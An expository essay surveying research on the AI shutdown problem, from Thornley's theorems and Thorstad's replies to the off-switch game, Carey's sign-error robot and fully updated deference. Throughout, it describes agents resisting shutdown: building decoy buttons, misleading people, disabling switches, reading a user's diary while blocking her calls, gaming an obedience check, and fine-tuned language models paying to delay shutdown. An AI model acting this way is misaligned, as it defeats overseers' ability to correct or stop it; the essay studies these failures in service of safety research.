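The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. It adds an assumption called *completeness*, which means that given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley proves that if such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then it ranks anything better than X above Y and anything worse than X below Y.

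Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its life can be short or long, and it can discover from zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between a given short life and at most one long life. For example, if it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with four, it must prefer a long life with five facts to that short life. This leaves at least 30 pairs where the agent has a preference, and in many of them it would have a reason to want the shutdown button pressed or unpressed.

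Interference takes time and energy, so an agent might decide that it isn't worth the effort. The Third Theorem addresses this possibility by considering an agent patient enough to give up some progress now for a larger gain later, and to refuse a gain now that would lead to too large a loss later. For each such pair of trades, the agent must have at least one of two preferences. Either it would rather make the early sacrifice and stay on than keep the early progress and shut down, or it would rather shut down than stay on with some extra early progress and the later loss. More patient agents will make larger sacrifices.

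The fact-discovering agent shows how this works. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, and sees no value in an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It would then rather spend the whole first step keeping its shutdown button unpressed and discover 101 facts in the second than discover 50 facts in the first and shut down. It prefers to stay on only because it can't discover the 101 facts if it is off.

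### The search for an assumption to break

Thornley uses the theorems as a checklist. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the assumptions. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would violate one, but it would be useless. Impatient agents would give up less to interfere with the button, but they would also be worse at their jobs. Thornley thinks there is some promise in Stuart Armstrong's correction term, which makes the agent's preferences depend on the available options, but Soares and colleagues had already found problems with it.

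The natural assumption to drop is that the agent doesn't care about manipulation, which would mean training it to care. Thornley imagines putting an agent where it can block someone's path to the button and rewarding it for not doing so. After enough practice it reliably stands aside. But it may have learned only to dislike blocking people's paths, and it could still mislead them, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. Trainers could penalize each of these methods as they thought of it, but they still wouldn't know whether the agent had learned a general aversion to manipulation or a long list of specific ones. The list is more likely because there seems to be no simple rule for what counts as manipulating a button. By the Third Theorem, a patient agent may make some sacrifice to find a method that isn't on the list.

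The aversion might also be too weak. It could hold throughout training and then give way when the agent meets an opportunity far better than anything it has seen before.

Thornley's quick survey found no assumption that a useful agent could clearly do without and whose absence would clearly make it safe.

### The missing request

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad's version of the problem specifies the circumstances in which the agent should shut down, since different behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. It also replaces the button with a request, which people might make in any number of ways, and no longer forbids the agent from causing such a request. Thorstad focuses on circumstances in which the agent's actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe,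 because arguments about AI risk use the shutdown problem to explain why people couldn't simply switch off a dangerous machine.

In Thorstad's example, a dog has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it if left to itself, but prefers to drop it when its owner says "drop it". Someone who knew only the first preference would wrongly predict that the dog would eat it even after the command.

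Thorstad therefore adds an earlier stage to the model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. A request makes a press more likely, but it is also evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent continues. Suppose the agent now expects continuing to be worth −20 and, for simplicity, that the chances of a press stay the same.

| Option | Chance of a press | Score if continuing is worth 10 | Score if continuing is worth −20 |
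|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 | −17.6 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 7 | −8 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The ranking reverses, and the agent tries to get its shutdown button pressed. Thornley's second condition rules this out, but Thorstad's version allows it. The idea that a machine might learn from a human's wish to switch it off comes from an earlier model, the off-switch game.

Thorstad's other objection is to the assumption that the agent doesn't care about manipulation. The assumption may be plausible when nobody has asked for anything. But once somebody has, preventing a press of the shutdown button means defying a request, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes will not be indifferent to that. Thornley argues that such an aversion is hard to train. Thorstad replies that trainers need to instil it only if the agent is already inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas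 to stop. His dog, he notes, is often disobedient but "will not eat me", and the premise that "agents will not always do what we want" is similarly much weaker than the claim that they have such inclinations.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the older, informal argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. A machine may have several goals, and staying on could serve one of them while damaging another, such as respect for human preferences. A catastrophe would also set back many goals. The informal argument needs an account of which goals the machine has and how it weighs them.

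### What the request settles

The First Theorem still holds. An agent that expects −20 from continuing prefers to be off, and the theorem correctly predicts that it will try to get the shutdown button pressed. But Thorstad has shown that the theorem can't be used to predict which preference the agent will have when people most want it to stop.

But the figure of −20 assumes that the agent cares about whatever the humans are worried about. The fact-discovering agent cares only about facts, and it may learn nothing from a request except that a press is coming. If the request raises the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 when the agent leaves the button alone, then leaving it alone scores 4.6 instead of 7. Preventing the press still scores 9.4, so the request doubles what the agent gains by interfering.

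Adding the missing request does not settle what the agent will do, because two agents can hear the same request and do opposite things, depending on what they care about. Thornley wants a button that works even if training has given the agent the wrong goals, so he cannot assume that the agent respects requests. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect goals so wrong that an emphatic warning makes no difference. That is a fair question, and the theorems were not designed to answer it. But Thornley's worry about the strength of an aversion applies equally to respect for requests, since an agent may respect them and still want something else more.

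### A model of which goals training produces

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to describe the goals themselves. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward for each state of the world. Many different goals would have produced the same behaviour in training. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin after training, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

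Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down, while the others lead to other states, including some it can revisit repeatedly.

Suppose the one such place is a room, and repeated visits to it are worth three times the reward of a single visit after discounting. If the reward is 5 for shutdown and 1 for the room, the agent shuts down, because 5 is more than the 3 it would get by staying. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 15 and shutting down is worth 1, so the agent stays. Training never included either state, so it can't have made one arrangement more likely than the other. But swapping the rewards doesn't always make an agent that stays shut down instead. If the reward is 5 for the room and 4 for shutdown, the agent stays both before and after the swap.

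So with n rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour staying on, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That fraction is half with one room and 90% with nine.

Krakovna and Kramar turn this share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. Thorstad thinks this is implausible. Somebody who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, their experience with garden snakes would not affect how they treat the albino snake, and the chance that they walk away would fall with every additional bad thing they could do with it. Trained systems learn features such as theft and ownership and apply them to new cases. Thorstad also notes that "equally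 likely" has no settled meaning without a further rule when there are infinitely many possible reward functions.

CoinRun seems to support Thorstad on this point, although it is an example of training going wrong. The agent made a simple, systematic mistake by running to the end of the level, rather than picking at random from the goals that fitted its training. If learned goals carry over in systematic ways, whether an agent accepts shutdown in a new situation depends on what it learned from the old ones, and we can't find that out by counting goals.

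Krakovna and Kramar call equal likelihood a simplifying assumption and list it among those they would like to see relaxed. Another, which also matters, is that no reward is negative. If shutdown has a reward of -1 and each visit to the room has a reward of -2, the agent shuts down. It still shuts down after the two rewards are swapped, because three visits then total -3, which is worse than the -2 for shutdown.

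How they represent shutdown also matters. Their proof extends earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who found that most reward functions favour keeping options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) traces the conclusion about shutdown to modelling it as a state that leads only to itself, which an agent avoids because it rules out every other option. A machine whose owners switch it back on after repairs doesn't fit that description very well.

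The earlier theorems concerned agents that act optimally. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar kept the idealization but moved it from optimal behaviour to goals that fit the training data. That seems right. The swapping argument is sound, but the high probability of avoiding shutdown is an artefact of the model until there is reason to think that training is equally likely to pick any of those goals.

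### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's own response is to drop completeness. The fact-discovering agent had to have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs because it could compare every short life with every long one. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes training agents that prefer some lives to others of the same length but have no preference between lives of different lengths.

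They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. Their agent always takes a long life with five facts over a long life with four, but chooses at random between either of these and a short life with three. This can't be ordinary indifference, because someone indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a free biscuit they want, whereas this agent keeps choosing at random even after one option improves.

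To produce the behaviour, Thornley and colleagues have the agent repeat the same small world many times without any memory of earlier runs. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of possible lengths. m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant below 1, which they set at 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and three of the first four runs were long. In the fifth run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as many coins as it can.

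Two measures track whether this works. *Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

Pr(l) is the probability that a run has length l. With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

*Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose:

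Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins in runs of length l) / (most coins possible in runs of length l)

The coins are slightly discounted, so that sooner is better than later.

### From flipping coins to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random between short and long lives need not resist shutdown half the time, because outside a toy world it never chooses a length outright. It chooses between lotteries in which every length has some chance. For example, resisting might leave a 1% chance of early shutdown, and not resisting a 99% chance.

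They argue that a competent agent of the kind they describe won't give anything up to change those chances. They compare it to someone who is happy to let a wheel pick their ice cream and won't pay the shop a dollar to bias the wheel.

Suppose an agent scores 10 if it shuts down early and 20 if it shuts down late. Resisting lowers either score by one, to 9 or 19, but cuts the chance of early shutdown from 90% to 10%. This raises the expected score from 11 to 18, so an ordinary maximizer resists. The agent with same-length preferences compares early shutdown only with early shutdown, and late only with late. Resisting is worse in both comparisons, so this agent doesn't resist.

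The proof needs several more assumptions, including that the agent's preferences never run in a circle and that resisting shutdown nearly always uses resources the agent could have put toward its goals. Thornley and colleagues defend these assumptions at length but call the argument "somewhat speculative".

Its main attraction is that nobody has to define manipulation, as they would to train an aversion to it. The training reward depends on how long a run lasted, which is easy to observe. Thornley and colleagues hope that such a simple pattern will also carry over well to new situations. They admit that if it proves as hard to instil as good goals, it won't be much of a backup when training fails to instil those goals.

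The proposal guarantees nothing about the agent's successors. A reader of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later write-up of this work, asked about helpers the agent might create. The answer was that the agent would create them if doing so looked worthwhile for every possible length of its life. The reassurances were that exact copies would share the agent's preferences and that the agent wouldn't give up anything to keep the helpers secret.

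### Training results

Thornley and colleagues tested the new reward on a small board with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent has time to reach the coin worth 3 only if it presses the button. Otherwise, the best it can reach is the coin worth 2. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one.

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
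|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| New reward | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button. The others pressed it about half the time, took the best coin whether or not they pressed it, and learned about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

The reward divides by m, which nobody will know for a complicated task, so Thornley and colleagues repeated the training on another board without the division. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other.

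Each of these agents learned a single board. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many boards and tested them on new ones. Networks trained with one standard algorithm scored 0.75 on Neutrality, those trained with another scored 0.77, and both groups scored 0.74 on Usefulness. Their Usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents trained with an ordinary reward, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents had done better on the training boards, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random stops an agent from memorizing particular boards.

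They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long tasks. On new tasks, both models split their choices almost exactly evenly between the two lengths. Cullen and colleagues then used 500 questions to test whether models that choose randomly between lengths also accept shutdown. In each question, a model could accept a lower score at each length to make a later shutdown more likely. As in the example with 9 and 19 points, doing so raised the expected score.

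Before fine-tuning, Qwen paid with probability 0.62 and Llama with probability 0.42. Fine-tuning lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Both final figures are below the 0.5 expected from random choice, so the models had learned more than to choose at random. But in theory an agent with these preferences should never pay, and the models still sometimes did even though their same-length preferences were nearly perfect. Llama also learned a broader reluctance to influence shutdown than intended, which appeared even in control questions where influencing shutdown would have improved its score at every length.

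### Whether "useful" still means useful

Thorstad objects to these results because Usefulness leaves out what most people would mean by the word. If we ignore the discount, an agent that always presses the button on the three-coin board collects 3, and one that presses it half the time averages 2.5. Both can score a perfect 1 for Usefulness. If the far coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, and both agents could still score 1.

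Thorstad compares the second agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will prefer to have kept the money, so he shouldn't pay. The dodger ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how the button affects the length of its run. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and doubts that it is justified before anyone has shown that the danger is real.

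Both groups are open about the redefinition. Thornley and colleagues explain that scoring agents by total coins would reward agents for preferring longer lives, the preference they are trying to prevent. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the everyday meaning, and Thorstad notes that they are aware of the problem. Still, the gains of 11% and 18% can't answer the complaint, because they are gains in the redefined quantity.

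How much the tax matters depends on who should decide how long a machine runs. If people should decide, they may only want an agent that makes good use of whatever time it gets, and the design intends the agent not to give anything up for more time. But some jobs require a machine to keep itself running. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, the same reasoning might lead a delivery robot to skip a short detour to recharge, since for any given running time, the detour only takes time away from deliveries.

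Thornley's third condition, that the agent should "otherwise pursue goals competently", is consistent with both views. If competence includes staying switched on to get more done, it conflicts with the ban on preventing the button from being pressed, and someone has to decide which takes priority. If it means only making good use of the time available, the two are compatible and the redefined measure is the right one. Thornley has argued elsewhere that agents that won't sacrifice anything to influence their shutdown can also be useful in the everyday sense. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by training such agents and counting everything they achieve, however long the run lasts.

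## The off-switch game and who knows what

One of Thorstad's objections to Thornley's theorems was that a request to stop can be evidence that something is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had already built a model around that idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They noted that the corrections Soares and colleagues tried could at best make an agent indifferent to being switched off. They wanted to give the agent a positive reason to leave its off switch working, and did so by having it serve a human's preferences without knowing exactly what they are.

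### Why the robot waits

A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. U is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would hurt her. She knows U, but she can't simply write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability for each value that U might take. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing her. The payoff is U.
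- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can wait, which means telling her what it would like to do and letting her decide. The payoff is U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

The human and the robot always receive the same payoff. Choosing to wait is known as *deference*.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of saying yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and the payoff is 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

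The general proof is short. A rational human lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting pays U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as good as acting at once and at least as good as switching off. An option that never does worse than the others can't have a lower average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if the robot is very confident. For example, if the hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

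All of this depends on Alice's decision carrying information about U. If lightning had a 40% chance of disabling Rob before the booking went through, waiting in the first example would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6. Similarly, a robot that treats its operators' decisions as unrelated to U has no reason to consult them.

The off-switch game is the simplest of a family called *assistance games*, in which a machine tries to maximize a human's payoff, which it must infer from her behaviour. The older name for these games is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot that expects to take the children to the park on Saturday. The park is on fire, and their mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot not to go. A robot with a fixed instruction would push past her, while one playing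 an assistance game would conclude that she probably doesn't want the children to go.

### Mistakes, and questions that cost something

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that people are not perfectly rational. Their example was a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. To study the cases in between, they assumed that the human lets the robot go ahead with probability

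1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

When β is close to 0 she nearly always decides correctly, and when it is huge she might as well toss a coin. In between, she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

Δ = σ² × (how strongly her choice responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

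The robot waits when it is unsure and its owner is reliable, and otherwise acts on its own best guess. Designers could make it wait more by making it more uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is less useful to its owner, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, thought that neither the bell curve nor this pattern of mistakes was very natural. In their version the robot may have any beliefs about U, and the human simply has some chance of choosing wrongly. The value of waiting becomes

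p₊ r₊ e₊ + p₋ (1 − r₋) e₋

Here p₊ is the probability that the action is good, r₊ is the probability that Alice decides correctly about a good action, and e₊ is the average value of a good action. The symbols with a minus sign are the same quantities for a bad action. For the confident Rob, p₊ is 0.9, e₊ is 45, p₋ is 0.1 and e₋ is −5. If Alice is equally reliable about good and bad hotels, this Rob should ask her only if she is right more than 98.8% of the time. The less confident Rob should ask if she is right more than about 69% of the time.

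The error rate alone doesn't settle the matter. Suppose booking at once is worth 40 to the confident Rob, and he knows that Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

| How Alice goes wrong | Value of asking | What Rob does |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes to half of the bad hotels | 40.25 | Asks |
| Says no to one good hotel in 18, however good it is | 38.25 | Books |
| Says no only to good hotels worth less than 5 | 40.375 | Asks |

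The last two rows have the same r₊, so Wängberg and colleagues' formula would give them the same value. The formula assumes that she is as likely to turn down a wonderful hotel as a barely acceptable one. Adding "people sometimes make mistakes" to the story therefore leaves it underspecified unless we also state which mistakes they make.

The original game also assumes that being asked doesn't burden Alice, and its result depends on that assumption, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. An assistant that asked permission for every small step, such as rinsing each plate, would soon be useless. The confident Rob gains only 0.5 by asking, so if the interruption lowers Alice's payoff by more than that, she is better off if Rob books without asking.

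The game also ends after one decision, so a robot that switches off gives up only the action Alice has just rejected. If a hundred more decisions followed, Rob could respond to a rejection by staying on and proposing something better the next day, even if Alice had told it to switch off. Giving her a third answer, "not that, but stay on", removes the problem, because an order to switch off would then mean that she expects nothing better from Rob later. The proof also assumes that Alice is paying attention, a condition that some later definitions of corrigibility state explicitly.

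### Listening without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem about the value of information, a well-known version of which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. According to the theorem, if learning something takes no money, time or effort, you can't expect to make a worse decision by learning it first. Neth points out that Good's theorem relies on assumptions that robots may not satisfy.

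The off-switch game assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Some theories of rational choice instead allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. Such an agent may turn down free information because it might be misleading. People who are cautious in this way might want their machines to be the same, and those machines would not always ask a human.

The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditioning on what it learns. Neth doubts that any real machine could be certain of this. Exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible machine would recognize that its own updating might go wrong. Approximate conditioning is not enough for the theorem, since any chance of failure creates some situation in which an expected-utility maximizer should refuse to learn. This leaves a gap in the guarantee, but a small chance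 of failure might matter only in rather contrived situations.

I find this part of the argument less worrying than the next, in which Rob is an ideal reasoner but receives Alice's messages over an unreliable channel.

Suppose the line reverses Alice's yes or no 2% of the time. For the confident Rob, following the answer he hears is then worth about 39.7, less than the 40 from booking at once. If he asks anyway and hears a no, there is about a 16% chance that Alice said yes. He should still book, because a good hotel gains so much more than a bad one loses that booking has an expected value of about 2.8.

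To Rob, a rational Alice on a bad line is the same as an Alice who makes mistakes, and the same 98.8% threshold applies. But the example separates listening to Alice from obeying her, which the original game does not distinguish. By Good's theorem, listening to Alice never hurts Rob, but obeying her is worthwhile only if her answer is more reliable than Rob's own conclusion after hearing it.

### What each side can see

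So far Alice has known everything that matters. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption, because a powerful machine with more sensors and faster computation may well know things its operators don't. In their *partially observable off-switch game*, chance first picks a state of the world, and the human and the AI each receive an observation that may reveal part of it. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human decides whether to allow the action. The two players still share one payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

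Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code to delete the files, written for either version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

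| Human sees | Assistant sees legacy code | Assistant sees modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one.

Suppose the assistant always waits. A human with version 1.0 faces an even chance of 3 or −5, an average of −1, so she says no. With version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or 5, an average of 2, so she says yes. The expected payoff for the pair is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

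Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The human follows the same rule as before, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The only change is that legacy code now runs on version 1.0, where it works. No other pair of policies does as well. So even when the human is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what she wants, the best assistant runs the code without asking her half the time.

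The original story did not rule this out. It involved a robot, an off switch and a human who knew her own preferences, but it did not specify whether she also knew what the robot was about to do to her computer. In the 2016 model, she was assumed to know the value of the action.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues show exactly when the original result returns. The AI's observations are *redundant* if they add no information about the state beyond what the human's observations provide. In that case, the AI always waits in at least one optimal pair of policies. If instead the human's observations are redundant, the AI never waits in at least one optimal pair. The better-informed player can decide alone, because the other could never correct a mistake.

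In the original game, the robot has no information that the human lacks, so it can always wait for her decision. This works even if neither player knows the whole state. If the human could also see the code in the file-deletion game, the assistant could leave every decision to her, and the pair would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Between the two extremes, the AI doesn't always wait more as the human learns more. Another version of the game has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

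| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the human sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, running the code has a negative expected value whichever type it is, so she says no. If it starts with 2, she says yes. The assistant can do no better than to always wait, which gives an expected payoff of 6/6 = 1.

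Then the human learns to read the whole version number. She now says yes to versions 1.1 and 2.0 and no to version 1.0. If the assistant still always waited, they would earn 7/6, which is more than before. But they earn 8/6 if it runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. Her veto on version 1.0 prevents the loss of 5 when the code is type B but only throws away a gain of 1 when it is type A, so making the human better informed has led the assistant to wait less.

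Taking information away from the AI can also backfire. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes adds new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

An assistant that sees all of this should act immediately when there are many bugs and wait otherwise. When it waits, novices will say yes and experts will say no, so every good repair happens and no bad one does, for an average of 11/6 points. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", waiting in both cases would lose the 2 points from experts with many bugs, while acting in both would lose 1 point from experts with some. It therefore acts in both cases and waits only when there are few bugs, which lowers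 the average to 10/6.

These reversals depend more on which combinations of states the human and the assistant can together pick out than on what the human learns from the assistant's waiting. New information makes new combinations available, and the best of these may require more waiting or less. Waiting can also inform the human. In the first file-deletion game, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. But Garber and colleagues show that the reversals also happen when the human ignores the fact that the assistant has asked and relies only on what she sees herself.

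More information never lowers the payoff that the best pair of policies can achieve. But if the human infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asked her, giving her more information can lower the payoff, and an assistant that could choose what she sees might have a reason to withhold information from her.

### Letting them talk

In the file-deletion game, the assistant could just tell the human what kind of code it has, so Garber and colleagues add a round of messages before anyone acts, with no penalty for sending them. If the AI has enough different messages to report everything it sees, it can always wait, as in the original game. If the human can report everything she sees, the AI never needs to wait.

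Limited communication is less predictable. In one example, the assistant sees one of three things, two of which are rare. If it can't send a message, it should always wait, for an expected payoff of 7.5. If it can choose between two messages, it does better by acting unasked in the common case and waiting only in the two rare ones, using the message to tell the human which one has come up. This raises the expected payoff to 9.75. With three messages, it can report everything it sees and always wait again, for an expected payoff of 10.25.

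The middle step needs a small repair. With the payoffs that Garber and colleagues chose, an assistant with two messages could also earn 9.75 by always waiting and using one message for both the common case and one of the rare ones, so acting unasked only ties for the best policy. Raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie and preserves their claim that giving an AI one more message can turn it from an assistant that always asks into one that rarely does. They also give an example where the AI waits less after the human loses some of her messages.

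When an AI bypasses the human in these games, it does so because that is better for her. Garber and colleagues still see cause for concern, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. An AI that avoids the switch to maximize an incomplete payoff could do harm. They leave open how often their examples resemble real situations.

### A robot with a sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the payoff is wrong. In Carey's example, a robot can choose a safe option worth 1 to the human or a risky option worth either 2 or −50, depending on her preferences. The two values are equally likely, and she can tell the robot what to do.

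There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. If so, the robot believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever she tells it and however much it learns about which case it is in. As a result, she loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. No game can earn her more than 2, so she loses overall.

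An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot assigns a value of 0 to shutting down and at least 2 to carrying on. It is uncertain about her preferences, but every possibility it considers contains the same mistake.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe option and press the switch if the robot goes for the risky one. She earns 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.
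- If the robot can reach the risky outcome by a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes that route and she loses again.
- If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, the sound robot shuts down too, and she gets nothing.
- If the programmers use a simple form of utility indifference, the result depends on the detour. A robot that loses slightly by avoiding the switch will leave it alone, but one that gains slightly, perhaps by reusing the switch's parts, will avoid it.

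Carey also considers a safeguard from Smitha Milli and colleagues. The robot obeys all of the human's orders for a while and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. But suppose the robot can't tell shutting down apart from another action. When the human orders a shutdown, the robot records that she chose the other action, as it predicted, so it passes the check perfectly and then ignores her.

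None of this contradicts the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about what its payoff could be. Carey objects that an off switch is meant for when something has gone wrong, and the programmers' model of human values is among the things most likely to go wrong. Carey would prefer a small piece of code that checks for shutdown commands, that programmers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

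### A robot that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only by waiting for her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed this as an important limitation. They wrote that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

In the hotel example, suppose Rob could learn exactly what the hotel is worth to Alice by reading her diary. Blocking her calls, reading the diary and then deciding would be worth 18, the same as asking her. If there is any chance that she would make a mistake, blocking her calls and reading the diary is better.

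Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Suppose an AI has narrowed down what people want to two equally likely theories, and no single plan serves both. If it guesses, it scores 100 for the right theory and 0 for the wrong one, which averages 50. People act on the correct theory but are less capable, so they would score 60 without the AI. If the AI can only guess or shut down, it should therefore shut down.

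But it can also refuse to shut down, study people until it knows which theory is correct, and then score 100. An AI that anticipates this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

Making the correct theory impossible to learn doesn't help. The AI defers to people only because it believes they act on the correct theory, and if they do, it can learn the theory by watching them. If it couldn't learn any more, it would choose the plan that does best on average across the theories it still considered possible, and then behave like an agent with a fixed goal.

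With these numbers, resisting is good for people too, as long as one of the two theories is correct. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a case where none of the AI's theories is correct. An AI is certain that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. When they try to switch it off, it asks which colour they like, then kills everyone and makes red paperclips. This is a more dramatic form of Carey's sign error, since the AI is uncertain, but not about the thing it has got wrong.

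The essay includes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that if they had ruled out the exactly right goal but allowed one that differed by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they would manage alone. Yudkowsky answered that any rule for learning values that anyone now knows how to write down would lead the AI to a goal far from human values, and that acting on that goal would destroy everything people care about.

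Russell also pointed out that "stay on and keep observing" is an action. By the theorem, an AI that isn't sure the human would allow that action should ask her first. Yudkowsky argued that an AI can stop asking once it expects that more evidence wouldn't be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain.

Neither of them found an error in the other's mathematics. If one of the AI's theories is true and the human is rational, Russell's argument holds and the AI asks whether it may keep observing. If none of the theories is true, the human will sometimes forbid things that look good under all of them. The AI can explain this only as her mistake, so it will ignore her instructions as the driverless car ignores the toddler's.

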